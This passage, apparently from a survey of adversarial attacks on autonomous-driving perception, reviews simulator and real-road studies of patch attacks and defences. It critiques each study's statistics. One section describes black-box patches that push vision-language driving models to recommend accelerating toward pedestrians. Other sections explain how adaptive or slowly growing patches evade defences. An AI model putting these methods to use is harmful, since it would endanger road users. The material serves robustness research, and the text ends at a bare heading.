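In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. Their three attacks all alter the camera image without using a patch. Poltergeist imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. SNAL adds faint digital changes that make detectors report ghost objects. ESIA imitates electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across the image. The attacker has no access to the agent, and the LiDAR and other sensors keep working normally.

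Each agent drove a single route of 1,130 metres through dense traffic. The Leaderboard's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

$$DS=R\times 0.5^{n_{\text{ped}}}\times 0.6^{n_{\text{veh}}}\times 0.65^{n_{\text{static}}}\times 0.7^{n_{\text{red}}}\times 0.8^{n_{\text{stop}}}$$

The exponents are, in order, the numbers of collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and the numbers of red lights and stop signs that the car ran. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. The table gives the scores under attack, with SNAL and ESIA at their strongest settings.

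| Agent and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, Poltergeist | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, SNAL | 5.4 | 22 | 60 |
| Transfuser, ESIA | 0.26 | 100 | 22 |
| Interfuser, Poltergeist | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Interfuser, SNAL | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interfuser, ESIA | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser scored low because it had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck after 65% of the route. Its score was similarly low under continuous ESIA, but there it got stuck after about three metres and committed no infractions. Researchers need to see infractions and route completion separately to tell a dangerous car from an immobile one.

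Most of the other differences are hard to interpret. Each setting appears to have had only one run, and a single collision with another vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time before finishing the route, yet it finished in 16 of the 18 attacked runs and scored 100 in three of them. The coloured strips are unlikely to have improved its driving. Sahu and colleagues point out that a slight change in one command alters the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and that the simulator has some randomness. Repeated clean runs would have shown how much the score varies without an attack.

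Their detector, also called AD², receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive time steps. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block compares the three cameras' overlapping views, and a second compares the two time steps. The detector then outputs one of four labels: benign, Poltergeist, SNAL or ESIA.

On 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, AD² made no errors, while CyberDet, the best of the other detectors, scored 98.1%. AD² is also smaller, with 1.1 million parameters to CyberDet's 23.5 million, and faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor compared with CyberDet's 0.26. Both times are negligible beside the 50 milliseconds between the simulator's time steps.

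A defence that raises no false alarms on 1,780 benign samples could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, even if the samples are independent. At 20 decisions per second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour.

Agreement between time steps probably does not explain the result either. Some samples pair two clean frames, which the detector has to label benign, and others pair two attacked frames, which it has to label an attack. It also has to label a clean frame benign when the previous frame was attacked. Checking only whether the frames disagree would give the wrong answer in some of these cases, so the network must have learned what the blur, ghost objects and coloured strips in its training data look like. A printed poster does not corrupt the camera signal, and overlapping cameras would agree about it because it is really there.

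Sahu and colleagues tested AD² on recorded images without connecting it to a driving agent, so their results don't show what the car does after an alarm. They suggest switching to a backup controller that parks safely, but leave this to future work. With 120 false alarms an hour, such a controller would park the car every 30 seconds on average.

### Long failures in vision-language driving models

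Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, such as a description of the street and a recommended action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes. In one, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right.

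The attacker has only black-box access. The researchers add random variations to a patch, check how close in meaning each of the model's answers is to the desired sentence, and adjust the patch in the direction that works best. They used about 6,000 queries per patch.

Over both scenes, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0% of sampled frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without a patch. The test did not include a random patch for comparison. At the crossing, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of frames, down from 92.3%, and LeapVAD did so in 48.2%, down from 94.6%.

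The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene. The researchers sampled one frame every half second, so such a run lasts about three seconds or more. They conclude that temporal filtering is ineffective, because a filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would accept an error that lasts six to eight frames.

The researchers did not run a filter. Their inference is reasonable for the simple vote they describe, which would delay the unsafe action without preventing it, but it doesn't extend to every use of earlier frames. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames. If those mentions were independent, a system that stored each one for two further samples would have the pedestrian in memory $1-0.518^3$, or 86%, of the time. The mentions probably come in clusters, which would make the memory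 less useful, but the researchers could have measured this from the answers they already had.

The high success rate also partly explains the long runs. If a patch had a 75% chance of succeeding in each of ten frames, independently of the others, the longest run of successes would still average about five frames. OmniDrive, which according to Fernandez and colleagues processes each frame independently, had runs of 6.2 to 6.9 frames, so a model can fail for several seconds without any memory of earlier frames. The patch and the street change little from one sample to the next, which may be enough to produce such runs.

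The published figures for the highway are inconsistent. The billboard becomes visible at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. At one sample every half second, that leaves time for seven samples, not the stated eight to twelve, yet LeapVAD's longest run of failures there averaged 7.8 samples. The car may have driven more slowly than stated, or the recordings may have started earlier, so the length of these failures in seconds is uncertain. Sampling at this interval also skips 14 of every 15 frames from a camera recording 30 frames per second, so shorter interruptions could have gone unnoticed.

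Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but the scores measure only what the models recommended, not collisions or lane departures. The same group's companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes recording the approaches first and then testing different pairs of patches and models, which is level 2 in AVATAR's terms.

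The companion study tested whether a patch made for one model works on another. At the crossing, transferred patches succeeded in 64.7 to 79.4% of frames, and the researchers again conclude that the effect lasts long enough to defeat temporal filtering. A share of frames can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the failures were consecutive. The paper also reports 58.3 to 72.1% for what its definitions suggest is the same quantity. The study did test one defence, combining the answers of several models, which lowered attack success by 8 to 15 percentage points but left it at 58 to 64%.

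### A benchmark with real footage and a simulator

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested perception on both real footage (nuScenes) and simulation (CARLA). The two halves of their benchmark have too little in common to compare directly.

| | nuScenes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 3D boxes for ten classes | 2D boxes for cars |
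| Detectors | FCOS3D, PGD-Det | YOLOv3, YOLOv5 |
| Attack | faint change to every pixel | patch or painted texture on a car |
| Clean score | mAP of 29.8 and 31.7 | AP50 above 99 |
| Lowest attacked score | mAP of 2.6 | AP50 of 16.5 |

The similar relative losses, 91% and 83%, can't show whether CARLA predicts results on real footage, because the detector, task, attack and score differ as well as the source of the images. A fair comparison would use the same detector and patch, and place the patch on matching objects in CARLA and in the real footage.

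Each half also has a weakness. On nuScenes, a ten-step attack reduced PGD-Det only to 19.6, while a single-step attack reduced it to 8.8. More steps should do at least as much damage, so the settings of the longer attack were probably poor. In CARLA, a random patch on the car lowered YOLOv5's AP50 from 99.8 to 24.3 in one town, and the optimised patch lowered it to 16.5. The random patch thus caused 91% as large a drop as the optimised one in that town, and 66% in another. Random paint over the whole car had almost no effect, so the painted textures give clearer evidence of an adversarial effect.

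Agents drive in the third part of the benchmark, but the attack comes from other vehicles. When Li and colleagues trained surrounding cars to provoke collisions, the collision rate of one learned driving agent rose from 34% to 81% in one town. They never used the attacked detectors to control a car, even though they stress that a perception error doesn't necessarily affect the whole system.

### Defences that move the camera

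A closed loop can also help the defence. A patch that fools a detector from one angle may fail from another, so a robot can move and look again when its identification of an object is uncertain. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two networks. The perception network combines the current view $o_t$ with a stored summary $b_{t-1}$ of earlier views, then outputs a prediction and an updated summary. The policy network uses the summary to select the camera's next movement.

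In their analysis, the ideal policy chooses the view that most reduces uncertainty about the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, if a patch leaves the system undecided between two identities for a face, the entropy is 1 bit. A step forward might leave it at 1 bit, while a step to the side might raise the probability of one identity to 90% and lower the entropy to 0.47 bits. The policy would choose the side view.

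Wu and colleagues trained both networks together, using a simplified model of the surroundings through which they could compute gradients. They used many different substitute patches so that the system would not specialise in one attack. They report that, in tests of face recognition and object detection, the system reduced the success of attacks unseen in training by 95% on average without lowering accuracy on clean scenes.

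The successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, is trained to reduce errors and uncertainty over several steps, because choosing the best single step, as the earlier version did, can send the camera back to views it has already had. It also learns by trial and error, with a reward at each step, so it no longer needs a simulator that supplies gradients.

Fixed footage can't test either system, because the next frame is the same whichever way the policy moves. An excellent policy would score no better than one that moved at random. The test needs either a simulator that can render any view the policy might select, with the patch at the correct angle, or a real camera that can move.

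A car has less freedom to use such a defence than a robot in a room, because it has to stay in its lane and each extra view takes time. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than ten metres while taking three additional views a quarter of a second apart. In the pedestrian example, that delay would be enough to cause a collision where the car could otherwise have stopped safely from 20 metres away.

### Where the simulated car differs from a real one

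Closed-loop results depend on more parts of the simulator than open-loop ones, because the brakes, the tyres and the reactions of other drivers have to be accurate as well as the rendering. In the pedestrian example, if the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared but the real one brakes at only 5, the real car needs about 29 metres to stop after the failure instead of 23. With 25 metres available, the simulation would show a safe stop when the real car would hit her.

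Simulators can also hide the delay that a slow defence would cause on the road. Sahu and colleagues ran CARLA in a mode that pauses the simulation until the agent responds. A defence that took half a second per frame would cause no delay in that mode, but a real car would keep moving during that time. The models that Fernandez and colleagues tested have billions of parameters, so their computing time could matter as much as their answers.

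The software differs too, since no deployed vehicle uses the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked, as far as they know. Their experiments show that a GPS rule can override a corrupted steering prediction, and a manufacturer could check its own system for the same weakness or protection. But the results can't be used to estimate a crash rate for commercial cars, which may have other sensors, other rules and an emergency brake that works independently of the attacked model. Fernandez and colleagues call for tests with physical displays on a closed course, with real light, cameras and brakes.

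## Printed patches and vehicles on real roads

Printing, daylight and a real camera can weaken or change a patch in ways that a simulator may not reproduce, so researchers have to check tests in simulators and on altered footage against outdoor trials. Such trials are rare. Very few teams have tried the same attack on recorded images, in a simulator and outdoors, which would show how far the results agree.

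### One attack pasted, rendered and printed

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues made this comparison for semantic segmentation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). They pasted patches onto the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, rendered patches on three billboards in CARLA, and printed one as a poster. They optimised some patches with EOT, varying position, size and noise, and others without it, keeping the patch at the centre of the image. In CARLA they also made "scene-specific" patches, each optimised for one billboard with the same kind of projection as in CARLA-GeAR.

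The table gives the drop in mIoU, in percentage points, beyond the drop caused by a random pattern. Each value is an average over three fast networks (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet).

| Optimisation | Pasted, 150 × 300 pixels | Pasted, 300 × 600 pixels | Rendered on billboards | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without EOT | 19 | 46 | 0.4 | not tested |
| With EOT | 13 | 26 | 5 | pictures only |
| Scene-specific | not tested | not tested | 6 | not tested |

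The ranking of the attacks reverses between the pasted and rendered tests. Patches made without EOT did the most damage when pasted into recorded images, but almost none on a simulated billboard. For DDRNet, the large pasted version lowered mIoU to 0.09, compared with 0.65 for a random pattern, while the loss on the billboards was never more than one point.

Differences other than rendering could explain part of the fall from 26 or 13 points to 5. Nesti and colleagues retrained the networks on CARLA images and optimised new patches there. The pasted patches also covered about 2% or 9% of every image, whereas a billboard of 3.75 by 7.5 metres covers much less when the car is far away. Some simulated attacks were still strong, and the two strongest each lowered a network's score by 13 points.

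For the outdoor trial, the researchers collected 1,000 images by driving through their city with an action camera on the dashboard. They used these to optimise a patch against ICNet with EOT, then printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. The poster changed a sizeable area of the predicted segmentation, while a printed random pattern did not. Predictions for parts of the street far from the poster were unaffected, and the effect weakened as the distance between the poster and the camera increased.

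Nesti and colleagues conclude that the attacks are notably less effective in the real world, and they question the attacks' practical relevance. The evidence for the printed patch is thin, because the main paper illustrates the result with pictures and gives no mIoU. The poster also measured only two square metres, compared with 28 for the simulated billboards. From ten metres away, it looks as wide as one of those billboards would from 37.5 metres. Its limited effect could therefore come from its size, the printing or the real street, which the trial does not separate.

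In a follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) again found that the damage often extended little beyond the area around the patch. This could still be dangerous if a pedestrian is standing beside the poster. The researchers also adapted an existing patch detector to segmentation networks, made it run in real time and evaluated it in real-world scenes.

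A patch made in simulation can still work after it is printed. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers trained a patch in a simulator and printed it, and it made a network label a real blue cylinder as a cube. Their 100 photographs show simple shapes in ten arrangements from ten viewpoints, so the test did not cover the distances, weather and clutter of a street.

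### Voting on filmed traffic signs

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) tested a video defence on filmed objects. The detector, VisionGuard*, decides whether a traffic sign has been tampered with. For each frame, it runs the sign classifier on the image and on a copy with altered brightness. If the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it counts the frame as attacked. It then takes a majority vote over a window of recent frames showing the same sign.

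Kaur and colleagues prove that the vote is more accurate than a single frame under three conditions. The errors in different frames must be independent, the single-frame accuracy $p$ must exceed one half, and the number of frames $L$ must satisfy

$$L>\frac{2\,[\ln 2-\ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

This gives 81 frames for an accuracy of 60% and 10 for 90%. (A caption in the paper gives about half these values, which doesn't match the formula.) Windows of this length guarantee an improvement, but much shorter ones can also help. With an accuracy of 90% and independent errors, a vote over three frames is right 97.2% of the time.

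On the images used to set its threshold, the single-frame detector caught 80% of attacked signs and wrongly flagged 19% of clean ones. If errors were independent, a majority of eleven frames would catch

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{11-k}\approx 98.8\%$$

of attacked signs, and the same sum with 0.19 in place of 0.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The vote would thus turn a mediocre detector into a very good one.

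But neighbouring frames are correlated. As a simple model, suppose that in half of all windows every frame gives the same result, because the sign, the light and the angle hardly change, and that in the other half the errors are independent. The vote then catches $0.5\times80\%+0.5\times98.8\%$, or 89%, of attacks, and its false-alarm rate is about 10%. Voting makes a detector worse if it is wrong more often than right. With eleven independent frames, an accuracy of 40% falls to 25%.

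The filmed tests show both problems. The researchers used a phone to film stop, yield and 35 mph signs in daylight, with and without stickers, starting from about 15 metres away. The stickers came from an established attack, RP2, and made the classifier misread the signs. The table gives the share of frames in which VisionGuard* correctly reported a sign as clean or attacked.

| Sign | Current frame only | With 10 past frames | With 30 past frames | With all past frames |
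|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Speed limit, clean | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Yield, clean | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, stickered | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit, stickered | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, stickered | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Adding ten past frames to the vote raised the accuracy on clean stop signs only from 87.4% to 88.6%. If the errors had been independent, it would have risen to about 99.9%. The errors evidently occurred in consecutive frames or were concentrated in a few videos, so a vote over so few frames could not remove most of them.

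Using the whole video lowered the accuracy on stickered yield signs to 83.3%. That would fit six videos, with the vote completely wrong on one, although the paper mentions five videos. A vote over a long window tends to get a sign entirely right or entirely wrong.

Kaur and colleagues also tested two other single-frame detectors in the same voting scheme. One, designed for faint digital noise, recognised stickered speed-limit signs in only 34% of frames. This fell to 11.2% when the vote included all past frames, as the theory predicts for a detector that recognises fewer than half of single frames correctly.

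The videos last 12 seconds on average, so the camera approached at walking pace at most. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, enough time to record about 32 frames at 30 frames per second. The column with 30 past frames therefore shows the longest history such a car could use at this range. Consecutive frames would differ more at that speed, which might make the errors less correlated and the vote more useful, but faster driving would also add blur. The vote takes microseconds, and checking each image took 18 milliseconds on a server processor.

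### Following a patch on a moving T-shirt

VisionGuard* reports an attack but does not correct the classifier's output. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a combined software and hardware system that also removes the patch. Themis searches the first layer of the detector for small regions with many unusually strong activations. It then covers each of these regions in turn and runs the detector again. If the prediction changes for only one region, Themis treats that region as the patch.

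These repeated runs take time, so Themis does the full search only on key frames, one frame in ten. For the frames in between, it estimates optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels from one frame to the next, and moves the mask accordingly. A faster version instead moves the key frame's cleaned features and skips most of the detector's computation.

For the filmed tests, Han and colleagues used another team's published videos of people wearing an adversarial T-shirt indoors and outdoors. The shirt's pattern, which creases and stretches as the wearer moves, makes the YOLOv2 detector miss the person. Without a defence, the detector found people in 4.4% of cases and its average mAP was 0.03. Themis raised the detection rate to more than 93.8% and the average mAP to 0.66.

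Moving the mask by optical flow lowered mAP by less than 0.03 compared with a full search on every frame. Moving the features lowered it by 0.15, mainly because the boxes became less accurate. With the loosest standard for a correct box, the faster version did as well as the full search.

In simulations of a specialised chip, a full search on every frame made detection take 3.3 times as long, while the optical-flow version made it take 16 to 25% longer. Han and colleagues also ran Themis on a programmable circuit board, where it processed 22 frames per second with the moving mask and 35 with the moving features. The manufacturer's undefended demonstration processed 24.

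The synthetic tests used still images with patches pasted onto them, so they involved neither optical flow nor a moving patch.

| Images | Attacked, no defence | LGS | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC | 11.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% |
| LSP | 6.8% | 23.3% | 91.3% |
| COCO | 22.8% | 70.8% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet | 14.0% | 59.1% | 85.8% |

These detection rates show that the search on key frames works on many different pictures. Only the T-shirt videos test whether the mask stays on a real, moving patch, and those videos have no results for LGS or any other defence. They also have no score for the same people in ordinary shirts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the attack.

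The published averages also don't show when the misses happened, which matters because if the search fails on a key frame, the error carries over to the next nine frames. A patch that comes into view just after a key frame also stays unmasked until the next one, up to 0.3 seconds later at 30 frames per second. A person walking towards a camera changes little in that time, but a car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres.

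### Photographs of printed patches

Still photographs cover many more printed patches and places than these videos do. APRICOT, a dataset published in 2020, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles in different light. Such photographs are useful for checking whether a single-frame method, such as ZMask or the key-frame search in Themis, can find a printed patch.

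Still photographs can't be used to test what a defence does between frames. With a single photograph, VisionGuard* has only one vote, Themis has no movement to estimate, and ADAV has no output from half a second earlier. Repeating the photograph to make a video doesn't help, because nothing in it would move, and a mask that was correct once would stay correct. Placing different photographs of the same patch in a row would make the viewpoint and light jump in a way that no camera on a car would record.

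### Published attacks on production cars

The defences above protect research models, but a production car has its own camera, software and display, any of which could stop an attack that works on a research model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system and reports that its altered signs fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions. Later tests on commercial cars were also small, each covering one car model and trying each attack once.

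Wang and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), each of which had already worked on detection models it was not designed for. None of the three teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks, optimised each against two public detectors and printed the patterns. They then drove the cars towards the altered signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives.

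The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original papers was 51.6% against unfamiliar research models. The published rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE, which had the highest rate (89.8%), fooled none of the cars, while RP2, which had the lowest (18.9%), produced one of the two successes.

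Two of the six patterns worked against one car's stop-sign function, and these were the only successes. The same car read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. An average over all cars hides that this car would have missed certain stop signs on every approach, while most drivers in the test would have been safe from these patterns.

### How a car's memory changes the result

A production car doesn't show its detections frame by frame. The three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only after they had passed the sign. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each approach to a sign by whether the display showed the correct sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and at the moment it passes a speed limit sign.

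To test whether the cars stored signs in memory, the researchers parked each one, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute, and the SysHA score models this memory.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. For the same three attacks on six research models, they measured an average success of 39.1% per frame but a SysHA of only 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars. However, the only car without the memory resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled has it, so memory can't explain the differences between these cars. Their detectors may differ from the public ones, or the manufacturers may have added defences that outsiders cannot identify.

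The test speed also favoured the cars that remember signs. The car park's limit was 5 mph, and at that speed an approach from 50 metres takes about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it takes 3.7 seconds. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in any one second, SysHA gives

$$0.9^{22.4}\approx 9\%\quad\text{at 5 mph}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{3.7}\approx 68\%\quad\text{at 30 mph}$$

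An attack that failed in the car park might thus work on an ordinary road, although motion blur and vibration could weaken it there.

The 6.7% also applies only to hiding attacks, because Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars. By their own measures, fake signs should be the easier attack. On the six research models, SIB's hiding version reached a SysHA of 12.4%, while its appearing version reached a SysAA (the corresponding score for appearing attacks) of 64.2%.

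### Why outdoor results are hard to repeat

Three failures in three runs do not prove that an attack always fails. An attack that works on half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row with a probability of one in eight, and even a true success rate of 63% is compatible with three failures at the usual 95% level. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same result, since each approach already gives the car many chances to read the sign. Those repeated readings make each run more informative about that sign in that light, but they are weak evidence about another street or another day.

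The light also changes during a long series of runs. Testing 14 signs three times each took the researchers over two hours per car, or about three minutes per run. Suppose a defence reduces an attack's success from 30% to 10% of approaches. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 62 runs with the defence and 62 without. At three minutes each, these would take more than six hours. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux by testing only between one and four o'clock on sunny afternoons.

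Alternating runs with and without the defence would keep changing light from biasing the comparison. Where the software allows it, a better method is to record one drive and run the detector on the footage twice, once with the defence and once without, which makes the comparison exact. This doesn't work in a closed-loop test, where the detector's output controls the car, so each condition needs its own drive.

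The choice of site also limits these tests. Nesti and colleagues had trouble finding a street corner that had little traffic and that the network segmented well, and a large, rigid, high-resolution print was expensive. Wang and colleagues used an empty roof for safety. Both choices exclude the crowded junctions where an error would be most dangerous and passing vehicles would sometimes cover the patch.

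An outsider also can't switch off a defence in a production car to measure what it contributes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They calculated this from the total sales of five brands but tested only four models, each from a different one of those brands, and other models of a brand may use different cameras or software. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers, who may since have changed the systems, so a later test of the same model might not test the same software.

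## Tests against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops patches designed without it in mind can still fail against an attacker who takes it into account. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measured this difference with printed shirts and trousers. They optimised each pattern on a 3D model of a person, filmed two people turning in a circle in the finished clothes, and calculated the share of frames in which a Faster R-CNN detector missed the wearer. The table gives this share for six of the nine defences they tested. Each column is one set of clothes, named after the detectors that the attacker optimised it against.

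| Defence under test | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector | Three detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Local gradients smoothing (LGS) | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD, which filters unusually busy regions | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| FNC, which limits strong activations | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
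| Jedi, which looks for high entropy | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard, a trained patch detector | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training was almost completely effective against the first set of clothes, but once the attacker optimised against the trained detector, the clothes hid the wearer in three quarters of frames. The attacker optimised the last set against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC, and it also defeated the other seven defences. NAPGuard's rates were the same as the undefended detector's for every set, so it probably never detected the pattern.

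All nine defences process one image at a time, and Zhang and colleagues scored the frames separately. The rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per set, and the frames come from only two people. The filmed results also include no random or ordinary clothes.

FNC's protection also depends on patch size. In a separate test on still images, it kept average precision above 53% against an adaptive patch of the usual size, but gave no significant benefit against one 1.5 times as wide.

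Some defences fail against a patch that is merely unfamiliar. The unified evaluation by Zheng and colleagues covers 11 defences and 94,000 single images. In it, a detector protected by SAC, a trained patch-segmentation network, scored an average precision of 4.2% against a clothing pattern called AdvCloak. After the researchers retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, the score rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

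### Optimising through the defence

A defence with memory processes each camera frame $o_t$ together with the information $h_{t-1}$ that it stored earlier. With $C$ again standing for the camera's view of the scene $s_t$ containing patch $\delta$, an adaptive attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(y_1,\dots,y_T)\big],\qquad (y_t,h_t)=D(o_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad o_t=C(s_t,\delta)$$

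where $D$ is the vision model and defence together and $y_t$ their output, including any alarm. The average covers many different approaches to the patch. $J$ should be low when the system fails for a long run of frames without raising an alarm. The same $\delta$ appears in every frame. Its gradient has to include the effect of each frame on the stored information, since a patch might do best by causing little disturbance at first and more damage later.

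Thresholds block these gradients. If a defence masks every region that scores above 0.5, a change that lowers a region's score from 0.70 to 0.69 does not affect the output, so the attacker cannot tell that it helped.

Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, show how to attack two optical-flow defences that block gradients. LGS darkens regions of sharp texture, while ILP fills them in from their surroundings. The attack runs the real defence to obtain the output, but replaces the steps that block gradients with simple substitutes when it computes gradients. Some pixels still provide no gradient, so the attack also penalises sharp texture in the patch, which helps the patch stay below the defence's threshold. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of substitution for CARLA's renderer.

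The researchers tested seven flow networks on pairs of frames from KITTI driving recordings, with a patch 100 pixels wide. The table shows an old network, FlowNetC, and a much more accurate one, RAFT. The clean error is the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true movement. The other columns show how much the patch changed the prediction outside the area it covered.

| Network and defence | Clean error | Shift, ordinary patch | Shift, adaptive patch |
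|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, none | 15.42 | 73.74 | – |
| FlowNetC, LGS | 16.70 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| FlowNetC, ILP | 16.46 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| RAFT, none | 0.63 | 0.33 | – |
| RAFT, LGS | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| RAFT, ILP | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Both defences seemed to protect FlowNetC until the attacker adapted the patch to them. Against the adapted patch, LGS still removed about two thirds of the original damage and ILP a quarter. Adapting the patch made little difference with RAFT, because the defences had already more than doubled its error on clean frames.

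Scheurer and colleagues conclude that the defences make every network except FlowNetC less robust. However, they measure how far an attack shifts the defended prediction from the defended prediction on a clean frame, not how far it is from the truth, so a prediction that improves under attack also counts as less robust. This can happen because both defences judge texture relative to the sharpest texture in the image. When a patch has very sharp texture, they filter the patch and less of the rest of the street, where the prediction can then improve. The researchers confirmed the mechanism with a plain checkerboard, which shifted RAFT's prediction by 0.19 pixels without a defence and by 1.45 pixels with LGS. RAFT's higher error on clean frames is better evidence against using these defences with it than the shift under attack.

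A weak defence can also look strong because its gradients are hard to compute. In Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests on single images, the attack easily defeated SAC but not PAD. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes the attack hard to optimise. But a successful patch may exist even if the optimisation fails to find one, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warned in 2018. An attack that used substitute gradients or searched without gradients would test PAD better.

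The evaluation gives a more convincing reason why ZMask and Jedi are relatively strong. They look for strong activations or high entropy, and an attacker who suppresses these also weakens the patch. The parameter $\beta$ controlled this trade-off in the ACAT video test. However, the filmed clothes defeated Jedi in 87.5% of frames, so its advantage may not extend to patterns that cover most of the body.

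### Weak points that appear only in a sequence

Testing a defence on separate images can't show how it handles an attack that starts at an awkward moment or changes slowly. The conditions below test for these weaknesses.

| Condition | Possible failure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in view from the first frame | The defence stores attacked frames as its clean reference | Time until the first correct output |
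| Patch grows slowly from a few pixels | Each change is too small to raise an alarm | Size and distance at first detection |
| Patch disappears behind posts or vehicles and returns | The defence discards what it has learned | Unprotected frames after each reset |
| Pattern designed to trigger the defence | The defence masks part of the real street | Real objects lost, and alarms per hour |

ADAV, for example, needs half a second of clean output to start, so its published test never covered the first condition.

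Slow growth can defeat any defence whose idea of normal follows recent frames. Suppose that a defence keeps a running average $r_t$ of some measurement $x_t$ and raises an alarm when the new value exceeds the average by more than $k$:

$$r_t=r_{t-1}+a\,(x_t-r_{t-1}),\qquad \text{alarm if } x_t-r_{t-1}>k$$

If the patch raises $x_t$ by $g$ in every frame, the gap between the new value and the average levels off at $g/a$. With $a=0.1$ and $k=5$, growth of 0.5 per frame never raises an alarm. After 100 frames the measurement has risen by 50, ten times the sudden rise needed to trigger an alarm. A fixed reference would catch this, but it would also raise alarms when the car drove from sunlight into a tunnel.

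A rule about duration creates a similar weak point. The detector in *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) counts only attacks that outlast a tracker's memory. If that memory is nine frames, an error that drops below the threshold in every ninth frame raises no alarm. This is reasonable if the error hides a pedestrian, because the tracker would retain her, but less so if it gives her the wrong position or class. The published test inserted frames altered with digital noise and brightness changes into BDD100K and Cityscapes video. It did not include an attack designed to stay within the time limit.

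### Comparing a frame with its predecessors

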